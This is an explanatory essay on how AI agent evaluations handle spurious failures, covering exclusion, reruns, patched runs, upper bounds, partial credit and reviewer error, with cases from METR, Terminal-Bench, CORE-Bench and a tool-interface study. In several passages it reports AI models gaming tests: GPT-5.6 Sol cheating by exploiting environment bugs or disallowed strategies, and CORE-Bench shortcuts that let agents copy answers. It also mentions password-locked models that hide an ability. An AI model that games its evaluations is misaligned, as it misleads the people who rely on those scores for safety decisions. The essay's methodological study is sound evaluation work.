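METR's June 2026 evaluation of GPT-5.6 Sol, an OpenAI model, shows how much information an evaluation can lose by excluding runs. The runs in dispute were cheating attempts rather than spurious failures, but the statistical problem is the same because discarding either kind removes runs from the data. METR defines cheating as exploiting bugs in the test environment or using strategies that the task disallows. It detected a higher rate of cheating from GPT-5.6 Sol than from any other public model it had tested with the same basic scaffold.

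METR's standard method counts cheating attempts as failures, which gave a 50% time horizon of about 11.3 hours, with a 95% confidence interval of 5 to 40 hours. When METR discarded the attempts instead, several informative long tasks had no data left. The estimate rose to 71 hours, and the interval widened to 13 to 11,400 hours. The upper end is more than five years of full-time human work. Counting the attempts as successes gave a figure above 270 hours, well beyond the range in which METR considers its tasks reliable.

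The interval became so wide because long tasks provide most of the evidence about a strong model's time horizon. With several of them excluded, the data could no longer rule out extremely long horizons. The ratio of the interval's upper bound to its lower bound rose from 8 to almost 900.

Leaving out the disputed runs doesn't necessarily make the 71-hour estimate more accurate. It assumes that, without cheating, the model would have done about as well on those runs as it did in its honest attempts. That is too generous if the model tended to cheat when it couldn't find a legitimate solution. Counting the disputed runs as failures could be too harsh, because the model might have solved some of those tasks honestly. METR didn't regard any of the three figures as a robust measurement. It relied instead on other benchmark scores from OpenAI and the long-term trend in AI progress to judge that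 GPT-5.6 Sol wasn't far ahead of other leading models and wouldn't enable fully automated AI research.

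## Repairing the fault and running the task again

An evaluator who repairs a fault and runs the affected tasks again can measure how often the agent succeeds on them without the fault, rather than excluding the affected runs and having to assume that rate. But rerunning tasks can also change the success rate for reasons unrelated to the fault.

### From finding the fault to rescoring

The evaluator first has to find out what went wrong, and the logs don't always show it. *Can LLMs Improve Their Own Harness?* (2026) recorded 105 attempts besides the 2,025 it scored. For 49 of them, the logs showed a fault at the model provider, usually a server timeout. Validation checks blocked another 11. The remaining 45 stopped while a request to the model was still unanswered, with no recorded reason, and the study did not determine the cause.

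An evaluator who doesn't know why a run crashed can retry it but can't repair the fault. Retrying crashed runs until they finish gives, on average, the same success rate as excluding the crashes. In the earlier example, the agent runs out of memory whenever it installs heavy packages. If the evaluator keeps restarting the crashed runs under the same memory limit, every run eventually takes the lean approach, and 75% succeed instead of the correct 60%. Retries are therefore suitable after a brief network outage, but they can bias the success rate when a crash depends on what the agent chose to do.

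Inspect, the UK AI Security Institute's testing software, can automatically retry runs that end in a software error. *Handling Errors*, part of Inspect's documentation, warns that if the error comes from a bug in the agent that only certain inputs trigger, the agent gets more attempts at those inputs and may succeed on them more often. It advises evaluators to check afterwards whether the retried runs have noticeably different results from the rest.

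After fixing a fault, the evaluator can run a known correct solution in the repaired environment to see whether the task can now be completed. This doesn't show whether the checker, the software that scores the result, would accept a different correct solution or reject a wrong one.

Evaluators must then decide which runs to repeat. Under the version-numbering rules introduced with Terminal-Bench 4.0, this depends on what the repair changed. If it changed the instructions, tools, data, time or memory available to the agent, evaluators must run the task again. If it changed only the checker, they can regrade the agents' existing work, and if it changed only documentation, they can reuse the old scores. Regrading is cheaper than rerunning and adds no new chance variation, but evaluators can do it only if they saved the agent's answers or the final state of its environment.

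Finally, the evaluator replaces each old score with the new one. In the earlier 100-run example, 12 of 30 reruns succeeded, so the corrected success rate was 52%. Another 30 reruns might easily have produced 9 or 15 successes, for a rate of 49% or 55%. The evaluator can reduce this noise by repeating each affected run several times and averaging the results. Keeping only the best result would overstate the success rate, since an agent that succeeds 40% of the time will succeed at least once in three attempts 78% of the time.

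### Patching a run and letting it continue

An evaluator who corrects a fault while the agent is working doesn't have to restart the task. If a server fails nine hours into a ten-hour run, repairing it preserves nine hours of work. But the agent is also stuck with any mistakes it made before the failure, such as choosing a hopeless approach, whereas a restart would let it choose again.

The fault may also still affect the agent after it is repaired. The agent may have spent half its tokens on a broken tool, or concluded that a file doesn't exist when the tool simply couldn't find it. A patched run can then understate how well the agent would have done with working tools. But the person making the patch can also help too much, for example by telling the agent that the database is working again, which suggests that the database is worth using.

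Patching requires somebody to notice the fault in time, or software that can return an interrupted run to its earlier state. In tests on the interactive games of ARC-AGI-3, *Can LLMs Improve Their Own Harness?* replayed recorded runs to restore interrupted ones. Its checks blocked eight recovery attempts because the replay diverged from the original, five times in the model's responses and three times in the game. Its final scores included 17 runs restarted from the beginning.

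### The second chance hidden in a rerun

Rerunning only the failed runs is cheaper than repeating everything, but it can raise the success rate even if the repair does nothing. Suppose an agent completes a task with probability p, and the evaluator mistakes a share m of its real failures for spurious ones. The first attempts produce a success rate of p. Of the remaining 1 − p, the evaluator reruns a share m, and the agent succeeds in a share p of those. The reported success rate is

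p + (1 − p)·m·p

If p is 40% and m is 25%, this comes to 40% + (60% × 25% × 40%) = 46%. The agent has gained six percentage points just from trying again. If the evaluator reviews the remaining failures in the same way, the gain grows. After n rounds the success rate is

1 − (1 − p)(1 − m·p)ⁿ

which is 56% after three rounds.

The gain depends on the mix of tasks. For each task it is m·p·(1 − p), which is largest when the agent succeeds half the time and zero when it always or never succeeds. If the agent succeeds 80% of the time on half of the tasks and never on the others, its average is still 40%, but mislabelling a quarter of the failures now adds only two points. Second chances therefore raise the score most on tasks near the limit of the agent's ability, which also provide much of the information about where that limit is.

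Rerunning only the failures can inflate the success rate, even if the evaluator labels every fault correctly, because the original successes still count and the failures get another attempt under better conditions. Suppose a slow tool affects all 100 runs of a task and reduces the agent's success rate from 50% to 40%. The evaluator replaces the tool and reruns the 60 failures, of which about 30 succeed. Adding the 40 original successes gives a success rate of about 70%, although the agent's rate with a working tool is 50%.

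Rerunning every affected run, including the successful ones, removes this gain because the agent can lose successes as well as add them. In the slow-tool example, the evaluator reruns all 100 and about 50 succeed. This method also protects the success rate from a mistaken diagnosis. If the evaluator wrongly believes that a fault affected 25 of 100 runs, chosen without regard to their results, about 10 of those 25 succeeded when p is 40%. Rerunning all 25 produces about 10 successes again, so the expected success rate stays the same.

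To repeat every run that the fault affected, the evaluator has to identify those runs by something other than their scores, such as the time of an outage or an error code from the tool. Reading only the failed transcripts misses the successes that the fault also affected. If a fault makes success impossible, though, every affected run is a failure, and rerunning the failures is enough. The remaining risk is that some of those failures were unrelated to the fault.

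### Rerunning every model

A fault may affect some models much more than others, so an evaluator who wants to compare models has reason to rerun all of them. Otherwise the newest model may be scored on the repaired tasks and the older ones on the faulty tasks.

The main objection to a full rerun is cost. In the results published with Terminal-Bench 4.0, one complete leaderboard run used 6.5 billion tokens for Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 and 21.6 billion for its Claude Sonnet 5. *Permission Denied* (2026), an evaluation of coding agents in restricted computer environments, had tested three earlier models with one version of Claude Code, Anthropic's scaffold for programming. When Opus 5 came out, that version didn't recognise the model's name, and every request failed before the agent received a usable response. The evaluators excluded those failures and tested Opus 5 with a newer version. They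 didn't rerun the earlier models on the newer version, both because of the cost and because they had deliberately frozen the original set-up.

This was a reasonable repair for measuring Opus 5, which hadn't yet had a real first attempt. But it slightly weakens comparisons with the other models, because any difference in scores might come partly from the newer Claude Code. *Permission Denied* records the exception and the affected runs in its released data.

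### What the repair must leave unchanged

A repair should restore the intended task without making it easier. When a task's instructions and its checker don't match, the evaluator can change either one. Z.ai, a Chinese AI company that published an earlier set of repairs to Terminal-Bench 2.0, changed the instructions to describe what the checker tested. The maintainers of version 2.1 more often changed the checker to accept any correct solution. *Benchmarks as Software* prefers the second approach because describing what the checker tests can give the agent part of the answer.

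Adding to the instructions doesn't always raise agents' success rates. In a task called query-optimize, the checker required agents to leave a database file unchanged, but this requirement was missing from the instructions. The repaired instructions include it, since a person would need to know it to do the task and it doesn't hint at how to do it. After the repair, the average success rate across agents fell from 50% to 43%.

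The repair should also work in cases other than the one that prompted it. METR makes this one of its conditions for treating a failure as spurious, since fixes for individual tasks can together amount to solving the test for the agent. Z.ai's version included a note on five tasks telling the agent that it couldn't read images directly and should find another method. This note may prevent a failure in one scaffold, but it is wrong for an agent that can read images. Version 2.1 left out such changes so that every agent would face the same tasks.

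Keeping everything else the same in the rerun is harder. Between the two attempts, the developer may have updated the scaffold, a website may have changed, or the servers may have become less busy. An evaluator who compares last month's scores with today's can mistake any of these changes for an effect of the repair. Running both the faulty and repaired versions again over the same period gives a better comparison.

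### Terminal-Bench 2.0 and 2.1

The repair of Terminal-Bench is one of the most thoroughly documented for an agent benchmark. Human reviewers and AI tools had checked version 2.0 before its release, but within months it had more than 50 open user reports of faulty tasks. *Benchmarks as Software* used a system of AI agents to investigate them. One agent gathered the task files, earlier runs and user reports. A second identified the likely fault and proposed a repair, and a third ran the known correct solution and challenged the diagnosis. The agents could only suggest changes, which human maintainers then reviewed.

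The reviews mattered because the system's flags only loosely matched the final list of repaired tasks. About 57% of the tasks it flagged were on the list, and it flagged 71% of the tasks on the list. These figures may overstate its accuracy, since its suggestions helped to produce the list.

The 28 repaired tasks had three kinds of fault, and some had more than one. In 16, the instructions didn't match the checker. Twelve depended on software packages, websites or other outside material that had changed since the benchmark's release. Eight had too little time, memory or computing power, or another environment problem. Terminal-Bench (2026), the announcement of version 2.1, credits Z.ai's earlier work with helping to repair 11 tasks.

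To measure the effect, the researchers ran 19 combinations of model and scaffold on both versions. These runs were separate from the leaderboard runs that had helped them find the faults. When tasks are selected partly for bad results, agents tend to do better on them the next time by chance alone, and running the old version again reduces this problem.

The average success rate across agents rose on 17 of the repaired tasks, fell on 10 and stayed the same on one. The table shows some of the largest changes.

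| Task | What the maintainers changed | Version 2.0 | Version 2.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| polyglot-c-py | Checker | 5% | 80% |
| caffe-cifar-10 | Instructions, environment, checker, time, memory and processors | 5% | 69% |
| polyglot-rust-c | Checker | 5% | 67% |
| sam-cell-seg | Instructions and checker | 0% | 53% |
| torch-tensor-parallelism | Instructions and memory | 15% | 67% |
| overfull-hbox | Reference solution | 53% | 37% |

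The first five rows account for about 63% of the total movement in success rates on the repaired tasks. *Benchmarks as Software* attributes these gains mainly to checkers that had rejected valid solutions. For polyglot-c-py this is easy to believe because only the checker changed. The maintainers changed so much about caffe-cifar-10 that the overall result can't show which repair changed the success rate.

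On overfull-hbox, a broken environment had left the old checker without a correct answer to compare against, so it accepted work that the repaired checker rejects. Rerunning only the failures would have made this error worse. The 53% of runs that had already passed would still have counted as passes, and if 37% of the rest had passed on a second attempt, the reported success rate would have been about 70%. Most of the other declines were only a few percentage points, such as 98% to 95% on one task, and could easily be due to chance.

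Across all 28 repaired tasks, the average success rate rose by about 13 points. This would raise the average on the full 89-task benchmark by about 4 points if results on the other tasks stayed the same. Individual agents' scores changed by much more or less than this. Claude Code running Opus 4.6 gained 12.1 points and rose three places, while the two weakest agents lost accuracy. Most of the repaired tasks were hard, so repairing them did little for agents that couldn't have solved them anyway.

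The overall ranking changed little, with a correlation of 0.958 between the two versions of the benchmark. An evaluator who only wanted to know which agents were broadly stronger could have used the faulty one. But an error of 12 points could change whether an agent meets a fixed threshold or outperforms one with a similar success rate.

### Two faults in a comparison of tool interfaces

Some faults look exactly like ordinary failures. *The Scaffolding Matters More Than the Interface* (Alier Forment, Casañ Guerrero and colleagues, 2026) compared two ways for coding agents to use outside services: the Model Context Protocol (MCP), which gives an agent a catalogue of structured operations, and an ordinary command line. Agents had to find an issue in an online code repository, make a supplied change, open a request to merge it, and report how many files a certain directory contained.

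The researchers checked the repository after each run instead of relying on the agent's own account. One of their five original checks compared the merge request with a particular issue number. However, the software that reset the repository between runs gave the issue a new number each time, so no agent could pass that check. The researchers removed it and calculated completion from the other four. They didn't need new runs, because the fault was in the scoring.

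The second fault did need a rerun. A formatting error in one scaffold's settings sent the MCP server the name of its password variable instead of the password, so the repository service rejected every call. The run otherwise looked normal. The agent had called MCP tools, spent a plausible amount and reported partial completion, and the log contained no error. Only the agent's closing message, which mentioned the variable, revealed the problem.

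The researchers corrected the password, confirmed that the server could now connect, and reran that combination of model and scaffold three times. It completed the task every time. The share of MCP spending that went to failed runs fell from more than 40% to 12.9%, because the faulty run had been the most expensive in the MCP group.

Rerunning only this combination was justified because the fault was specific to its settings. No agent could have used the server without a valid password, so the rerun didn't give the agent a second try after an ordinary failure. But the corrected figure is fragile, because only three of the 19 MCP runs failed and a few expensive runs determine most of the result. Alier Forment and colleagues advise reading it to one significant figure.

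The same study shows that a similar improvement could have followed a mistaken diagnosis. A small Qwen model failed the command-line version of the task under two scaffolds, Claude Code and opencode. When the researchers later repeated those combinations with nothing changed, each sometimes completed the task. If they had changed something irrelevant after the first failures, a lucky rerun could have convinced them that the change worked. A larger model, GLM-5.2, failed all four attempts in another scaffold with MCP, which is better evidence of a persistent problem.

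### Rescoring Claude Opus 4.5 on CORE-Bench

CORE-Bench tests whether agents can reproduce a scientific paper's results using its code and data. In late 2025, Claude Opus 4.5's score on the benchmark's hardest version rose from 42% to 95%. The benchmark's developers describe the changes in *CORE-Bench is solved (using Opus 4.5 with Claude Code)*. A new scaffold accounts for about two-thirds of the increase, and corrections to the test account for the rest.

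The developers first ran the model in CORE-Agent, a standard scaffold they used to compare models. Nicholas Carlini, a researcher, ran it in Claude Code instead and contacted them with his results. One can calculate the number of tasks at each stage from the percentages on the official leaderboard, *CORE-Bench Hard*.

| Stage | Tasks completed | Success rate |
|---|---|---|
| CORE-Agent, original grading | 19 of 45 | 42.2% |
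| Claude Code, original grading | 35 of 45 | 77.8% |
| After removing an impossible task | 35 of 44 | 79.5% |
| After correcting the grading | 42 of 44 | 95.5% |

The impossible task required a dataset from a web address that no longer worked. The grading errors came from the range of answers the developers accepted, which they based on the variation between three runs of each task by hand. When all three results were identical, the range had no width, and the checker rejected answers that differed only by a tiny rounding error. Other tasks were worded so loosely that a valid interpretation counted as wrong.

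The developers say they regraded eight tasks as correct, which would give a score of 43 out of 44. But they also say the agent failed only two tasks, which matches the final score and implies that seven tasks changed from failure to success. The discrepancy changes the success rate by only about two percentage points.

CORE-Agent was working as designed, so switching to Claude Code was elicitation rather than the repair of a fault. The switch raised Claude Sonnet 4.5's score from 44% to 62% but lowered the older Opus 4.1's from 51% to 42%. The grading corrections did repair faults, and the developers could make them by examining the answers Opus 4.5 had already given.

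The leaderboard shows a hand-corrected score for only one entry, Opus 4.5 in Claude Code. The other agents may also have lost credit for correct answers, so comparing their scores with its 95.5% would be unfair. The 36-point gain from the new scaffold has the same problem, because both scaffolds' scores come from the original grading. The real gap could be smaller if the checker also rejected correct answers from CORE-Agent, or larger if the rejected answers came mostly from Claude Code.

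For a later revision, Nadgir, Kapoor and colleagues (*Life After Benchmark Saturation*, 2026) examined successes as well as failures. They found errors in 15 of the original tasks and shortcuts in 20, some of which let an agent copy an answer from existing files without reproducing the paper. They repaired or removed these tasks, added 10 new ones, and ran the agents again on a set of 39. Opus 4.5 scored 89.7% in Claude Code and 82.1% in CORE-Agent, a difference of only three tasks.

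This suggests that much of the earlier 36-point gap may have depended on the particular tasks and how the developers graded them. The evidence isn't conclusive, because the task set had changed and the model used extended reasoning only in the Claude Code run. The choice of scaffold also still matters. Nadgir and colleagues found that, on the same revised tasks, OpenAI's GPT-5.4 scored 51.3% in CORE-Agent and 94.9% in Codex CLI, OpenAI's own coding scaffold.

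## Reporting an adjusted upper bound

An evaluator who doesn't have the resources to repair a fault and rerun the task can instead report what the success rate would be if every spuriously failed run had succeeded. This takes much less work, since, as METR notes, detecting and correcting failures during a test can take a lot of labour. People often call the result an upper bound, but they also use that term for two other quantities, and a reader who confuses the three could badly misjudge what a model can do.

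### Three meanings of "upper bound"

In the earlier 100-run example, the agent succeeded 40 times, failed spuriously 30 times and had 30 real failures. Someone who asks for an upper bound on its success rate could mean any of these:

- **The upper end of a confidence interval.** This allows for luck. If the runs are independent, 40 successes out of 100 give a 95% confidence interval of about 31% to 50%. With more runs, the upper end would move closer to the agent's long-run success rate in the test, faults included.
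- **The count-as-success bound.** This allows for the faults by crediting all 30 spurious failures as successes, which gives 70%. More runs wouldn't lower it if the same faults kept occurring at the same rate.
- **A ceiling on ability.** This is the most the model could do under any elicitation, including methods that nobody has tried. The evaluator can't calculate it from the 100 runs, which all used one scaffold.

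Arguing that a model is too weak to be dangerous ideally requires an upper bound on its ability, at least under the elicitation that users or people who steal the model could realistically carry out. Neither 50% nor 70% is such a bound.

### Worst-case bounds for missing results

The count-as-success bound is the top of a range that economists use when some data are missing. Manski (2026), in *Coping with Inductive Risk When Theories are Underdetermined*, derives the range by splitting an overall rate into observed and unobserved parts. For an agent test, the missing data are the results that the spuriously failed runs would have had without the fault. Anywhere from none to all of those runs could have succeeded, so the range in the example is 40% to 70%.

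*Microeconometrics with Partial Identification* (2020) calls such limits worst-case bounds because they use no assumptions about the missing data and therefore cover every value the data allow. In an agent test, the bounds still assume that the evaluator was right to label 30 failures as real, meaning that those runs would have failed with working equipment too. Without that assumption, the evaluator could only say that the rate was between 40% and 100%.

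Manski separates this kind of uncertainty from sampling error, the effect of chance in a limited number of runs. To allow for both, the evaluator can take the lower end of a 95% interval around 40% and the upper end of one around 70%. If the runs are independent, this widens the range to about 31% to 78%. With 1,000 runs in the same proportions, the range would be about 37% to 73%, and more runs in those proportions could not narrow it below 30 percentage points.

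Runs often aren't independent, because agents attempt each task several times and an agent that fails a task once is more likely to fail it again. Suppose the 100 runs were five attempts at each of 20 tasks, and all five attempts at each task had the same outcome. The evaluator would effectively have 20 observations, and the range would be about 22% to 85%.

Stronger assumptions narrow the range but are easier to doubt, a tradeoff that Manski calls the Law of Decreasing Credibility. The assumption behind exclusion reduces the range to a single figure, 57%. Manski thinks assumptions of this kind are rarely credible unless randomisation determined which results went missing. The weaker assumption that the affected runs would have succeeded no more often than the others gives a range of 40% to 57%. That assumption would be reasonable if the faults mostly hit long tasks, but not if the agent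 tended to refuse easy ones.

An evaluator can also combine ranges from different test set-ups. In Manski's example, three doctors' records give ranges of 40–70%, 20–60% and 50–100% for their patients' chance of survival. If the true chance is the same for all three groups, it has to lie in all three ranges, so it is between 50% and 60%.

Suppose the evaluator repeats the 100 runs on a different cloud service and gets 30 successes and 20 spurious failures, which gives a range of 30% to 50%. If the agent would do equally well on both services without the faults, its success rate is between 40% and 50%, before allowing for sampling error. This combined range is narrower than either original range, even though the second service produced fewer successes.

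### Why full credit is usually too generous

The count-as-success bound is an accurate estimate only if every affected run would have succeeded without the fault. METR's preliminary evaluation of GPT-4o, an OpenAI model released in 2024, included a small test of this assumption.

Annotators first identified the most important mistake in each of 152 failed runs. METR classified 78 of these mistakes (51%) as spurious, 68 (45%) as real and 6 (4%) as tradeoffs. Bad reasoning was the most common type of mistake, at 28%, followed by flawed high-level plans and submitting an answer too early.

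The researchers then selected 10 failed runs, from five tasks, in which the agent had jumped to a conclusion that its earlier reasoning didn't support. They expected this mistake to be among the easiest to fix, partly because a weaker model, GPT-4-Turbo, had recognised the mistake in all 20 cases they showed it. They rewound each run to the point of the mistake, sampled new actions until one didn't contain it, and let the agent continue. They repeated this whenever the mistake came back.

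Four of the 10 patched runs succeeded. At that rate, 12 of the 30 spurious failures in the 100-run example would become successes, and the corrected success rate would be 52%, compared with 70% if all 30 were counted as successes. But 10 runs from five tasks are too few to estimate the rate precisely. Even if the runs were independent, the 95% confidence interval for the 40% success rate among patched runs would be about 17% to 69%.

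The result also depends on how many mistakes the evaluator corrects. Six patched runs still failed, three of them because the agent kept repeating nearly the same action until it ran out of tokens. METR lists repetitive behaviour as a spurious failure, so an evaluator could have patched those three runs again. If all three had then succeeded, the total would have been seven successes out of 10. A label based on the most important mistake in a run can't show how many more the agent would make after an evaluator corrected that one.

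### Why full credit doesn't give a ceiling on ability

The agent as tested would probably score below 70% if its spurious failures were fixed, but the same model might exceed 70% with better elicitation. The 70% bound still counts the 30 real failures as failures, and some of them might become successes in a different scaffold. Many of Claude Opus 4.5's failures on CORE-Bench disappeared when it moved from one working scaffold to another, and an evaluator who had counted only the runs with broken equipment as successes would have missed most of that improvement.

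Some spurious failures also go unnoticed. In the comparison of tool interfaces described earlier, a reviewer could easily have mistaken the run with the wrong password setting for a real failure and given it no credit.

These errors make the bound too low to be a true ceiling on ability. Crediting runs that would have failed anyway inflates it as an estimate of ability, and there is no reason to expect the two effects to cancel out.

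In its guidelines, METR therefore asks evaluators to declare, along with the corrected score, that they don't know of any easy way to improve the model's performance dramatically. If they add a safety margin, they should also declare that it is large enough to cover the gains from further elicitation, scale and time. METR suggests checking these declarations later, by having another team try to raise the score or by comparing the projected performance with what agents actually achieve.

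Evaluators can also test their elicitation methods on a "password-locked" model, trained to show an ability only when the prompt contains a password. If the methods fail to reveal the ability without the password, evaluators have reason to doubt low scores they get with those methods on other models.

### METR's evaluations of o1-preview and o1

In late 2024, METR tested o1-preview and the smaller o1-mini, two of OpenAI's first reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before they answer. The tasks measured autonomy and the ability to do AI research. Neither model did better than the best public model METR had already evaluated, but METR said it "could not confidently upper-bound their capabilities".

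The measured scores were unremarkable, but METR didn't know how much higher they could go. The models' reasoning and planning seemed strong, a small amount of work on the scaffold had raised their scores substantially, and many of the remaining failures looked fixable.

The same problem arose with o1, which OpenAI released in December 2024. METR tested an earlier version of the model. With a scaffold tailored to it, the model did about as well as people who had two hours for each task. Even with that scaffold, around 70% of all observed failures were likely spurious, according to METR's findings in OpenAI's system card, the safety report published with the model. The AI blogger Zvi quotes the passage in *The o1 System Card Is Not About o1*.

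Some of these failures involved incorrect use of the tools, and METR didn't know which tool formats OpenAI had used in training. The model also succeeded at a reasoning task that no public model had completed in METR's tests. For these reasons, METR didn't consider the two-hour result a good upper bound on what the model could achieve with further work.

Zvi argued that fixing even some of the spurious failures would greatly improve performance, and that problems with tool formats should be very easy to fix. He thought o1 might quickly reach the level of people given four or more hours per task.

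A METR staff member replied that METR's criteria for spurious failures were broad and included many problems that small scaffold changes probably wouldn't fix. In experiments with earlier models, about half of the issues METR classified as spurious could be fixed with little effort. The staff member still agreed that o1's abilities were hard to bound, and said that a few days of work had substantially improved o1-preview's performance.

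The reply is a good reason not to assume that 70% of failures would become successes. But "about half" was a rough personal estimate about earlier models, and it referred to kinds of issue, not runs. If the fixable issues were also the most common, fixing them would help with more than half of the affected runs.

OpenAI described its tests of dangerous abilities as a lower bound on the potential risks, because further prompting, further fine-tuning or a different scaffold could reveal more. Zvi objected that deciding whether a model is safe requires an upper bound.

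Evaluators can get closer to a true upper bound if they have an advantage over later users, such as permission to fine-tune the model or access to a version without refusal training. They can then measure performance under better conditions instead of guessing how many failures would have become successes. The resulting bound is convincing only if the advantage is at least as large as what users will gain from months of experimenting after release, and evaluators rarely get that much access.

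### Giving partial credit for expected fixes

An evaluator who has an estimate of how many spurious failures are fixable can give them partial credit. Two separate things have to happen before a failed run becomes a success. The fix has to work, and the agent then has to complete the rest of the task. If e is the share of failures that the fix would remove, and g is the success rate of those runs afterwards, then

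r = e × g

Suppose half of the 30 spurious failures in the example are fixable, and that the fixed runs would succeed as often as the unaffected ones, 57% of the time. Then r is about 0.29, the evaluator adds 8.6 successes to the original 40, and the corrected success rate is 49%. The table shows how much the corrected rate depends on these two estimates.

| Share fixable (e) | Success rate once fixed (g) | Corrected success rate |
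|---|---|---|
| 100% | 100% | 70% |
| 100% | 57% | 57% |
| 50% | 100% | 55% |
| 50% | 57% | 49% |
| 50% | 40% | 46% |

The row with 100% and 100% is the count-as-success bound, and the row with 100% and 57% is the same as exclusion. The 40% in the last row is the success rate in METR's patching experiment. That experiment provides evidence about g but almost none about e, because the researchers removed each mistake by hand and didn't have to find a general fix.

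Engineers who test weapons have long used a similar discount. The US Department of Defense's handbook *Reliability Growth Management* (2011) defines a "fix effectiveness factor" as the fraction by which a repair reduces the rate of a particular kind of failure. It warns that a repair rarely eliminates a kind of failure completely. If the factor is 0.70, 30% of those failures remain, so under a once widely used "adjustment procedure" engineers would count 10 of them as three.

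*Discrete Reliability Projection* (Snyder, Fregeau and Spalding, 2014) works through an example from an air-to-ground missile programme, using a method from Hall's (2008) dissertation. The missile succeeded in 16 of 27 trials, or 59%. The 11 failures had seven causes, and the estimated effectiveness of the repairs ranged from 70% to 95%. Counting all the failures as successes would give a success rate of 100%. Discounting each failure by the estimated effectiveness of its repair leaves the equivalent of 1.55 failures, so this adjustment alone gives 94%. Snyder and colleagues project a lower rate of 82%.

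Most of the difference comes from causes of failure that hadn't yet appeared. A complicated missile probably has many rare faults, and only some of them will show up in 27 trials. Hall's method therefore transfers some of the measured failure rate to unseen faults. The user has to assume how many possible faults the missile has, but the exact number matters little here, since assuming 50 gives 82.2% and assuming infinitely many gives 81.6%.

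The allowance for unseen faults is also relevant to AI agents, because an agent that gets past one mistake has more opportunity to make another, as happened in the repetitive GPT-4o runs. But the missile calculation doesn't transfer directly, because it counts a trial as successful if no fault occurs. Its fix effectiveness factor therefore corresponds only to e. An agent with no spurious failures left may still be unable to solve the task, so the evaluator also needs to estimate g.

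The handbook's projection models also assume that repairs introduce no new kinds of failure. This is doubtful for changes to an agent's instructions or training. METR's list of tradeoffs includes overcorrections, and an agent that has learned not to give up too early might use up its whole budget on a hopeless approach.

Even in weapons testing, the effectiveness estimates often come from engineers' judgment. The Department of Defense calls a figure based on these estimates a projection, to distinguish it from reliability demonstrated in tests. The 49% in the agent example is also a projection, because nobody has observed the 8.6 extra successes.

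### Whether such a wide range is useful

Statisticians have disagreed for decades about whether worst-case bounds are worth reporting. In 1954 William Cochran and two colleagues proposed a similarly cautious analysis for surveys that some people hadn't answered. Manski recounts that by 1977 Cochran considered the resulting error figures too large to be useful. *A First Course in Causal Inference* (2023) similarly criticizes worst-case bounds on a treatment's effect, because they often include zero and so can't show whether the treatment helps or harms.

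The same thing happens when an evaluator compares two agents. If one agent's success rate is between 40% and 70% and the other's is between 35% and 60%, the first could be anywhere from 20 percentage points worse to 35 points better. The evaluator can't say which agent is stronger without learning more about the affected runs.

A high rate of spurious failures can make the count-as-success bound almost useless. If 70% of an agent's failures are spurious, as METR estimated for o1, the bound can't be lower than 70%, because even if the agent failed all 100 of 100 runs, the evaluator would count 70 of them as successes. The bound therefore could never show that the agent is below a 50% threshold.

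Manski answers such objections by arguing that a wide range accurately reflects how little can be learned from the data. A strong assumption would give an evaluator a precise figure, but no more information about the missing results. People who disagree about the assumption can also still agree on the range, which is useful when a developer and an outside evaluator have different interests.

The range can also be enough to make a decision without rerunning anything. With the combined limits of 31% and 78%, an evaluator could conclude that the agent's success rate with the spurious failures fixed is probably below a threshold of 80%. If the threshold is 50%, the evaluator can't tell from the range whether the rate is above or below it, and has a good reason to do reruns.

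When reruns are impossible, Manski recommends choosing the action with the smallest maximum regret, where regret is how much worse the action turns out than the best choice would have been. Suppose taking unnecessary precautions would cause a loss of 1 unit and omitting necessary ones would cause a loss of 10. The maximum regret is then 1 for taking precautions and 10 for omitting them, so precautions are the better choice under this rule. The relative size of the losses is a value judgment that can't be derived from the test results, and reversing the losses would reverse the recommendation.

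A range can hide useful evidence if the evaluator reports nothing else. *Instrumental Variables* (2014) describes Manski's approach as "principled and coherent", but points out that two datasets can produce the same bounds even when one contains much stronger evidence about part of the population. Suppose two agents both have a range of 40% to 70%. One agent's spurious failures are spread evenly over all the tasks, while the other's are all on long tasks. The second agent's success rate is well established on short tasks but very uncertain on long ones. A reader can learn this only if the evaluator also reports results for short and long tasks separately.

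## Errors in the review and the analyst's freedom to choose

Every correction requires someone to decide which failures are spurious. Reviewers often read only some of the transcripts, and they misjudge some of those they read. An evaluator who prefers a particular result also has many opportunities to steer these decisions towards it.

### How a small review affects the result

Suppose an agent succeeds in 400 of 1,000 runs and fails in the other 600. The evaluator reads 20 randomly chosen failures and finds that 10 are spurious. If half of all the failures are spurious, the total is 300. Excluding them gives a success rate of 57%, and counting them as successes gives 70%, the same figures as in the earlier 100-run example.

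But 20 transcripts are too few to estimate the spurious share that precisely. The 95% confidence interval is roughly 30% to 70%, so there could be anywhere from 180 to 420 spurious failures. Reading more transcripts narrows the range.

| Failures reviewed | Found spurious | Likely total of spurious failures | Exclusion | Count as success |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 10 | 180–420 | 49–69% | 58–82% |
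| 100 | 50 | 242–358 | 53–62% | 64–76% |

Suppose a success rate above 60% would trigger stronger precautions. After reviewing 20 transcripts, an analyst can't tell whether the agent exceeds that threshold, whether they exclude spurious failures or count them as successes. After reviewing 100, the analyst can conclude that the agent exceeds it if they count spurious failures as successes, but still can't tell if they exclude them.

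These ranges account only for chance in which transcripts the evaluator read. They would be wider if a few broken tasks caused most of the failures, because several transcripts from one broken task provide little more information than one.

Repairing and rerunning doesn't avoid the problem if the evaluator repairs only the faults in those 20 transcripts. The reruns show how often 10 repaired runs succeed, but the evaluator still has to estimate how many of the other 580 failures were spurious.

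### Correcting for reviewers' mistakes

A reviewer who reads all 600 failures removes the sampling error but will still mislabel some of them. Sensitivity is the share of spurious failures that the reviewer labels as spurious, and specificity is the share of real failures that the reviewer labels as real. If π is the true spurious share, the share that the reviewer labels as spurious is

p = sensitivity × π + (1 − specificity) × (1 − π)

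The spurious failures that the reviewer recognises contribute sensitivity × π, and real failures that the reviewer mistakes for spurious ones contribute the rest. Solving for π gives

π = (p + specificity − 1) / (sensitivity + specificity − 1)

This is the Rogan–Gladen estimator, published in 1978 for estimating how common a disease is from the results of an imperfect test. *The Rogan-Gladen estimator for outcome misclassification* (Edwards, Zivich and colleagues, 2026) reviews its properties.

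If the reviewer labels half of the failures as spurious, with a sensitivity of 0.8 and a specificity of 0.9, the true share is (0.5 + 0.9 − 1) / (0.8 + 0.9 − 1) = 0.4/0.7, or about 57%. That makes about 343 spurious failures instead of the 300 the reviewer labelled. The reviewer recognised 274 of them, missed 69, and mislabelled 26 real failures as spurious. With the corrected total, excluding spurious failures gives a success rate of 61% instead of 57%, and counting them as successes gives 74% instead of 70%.

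The adjustment can also lower the result. A reviewer with this accuracy labels too few failures as spurious if more than a third of them are spurious, and too many if less than a third are.

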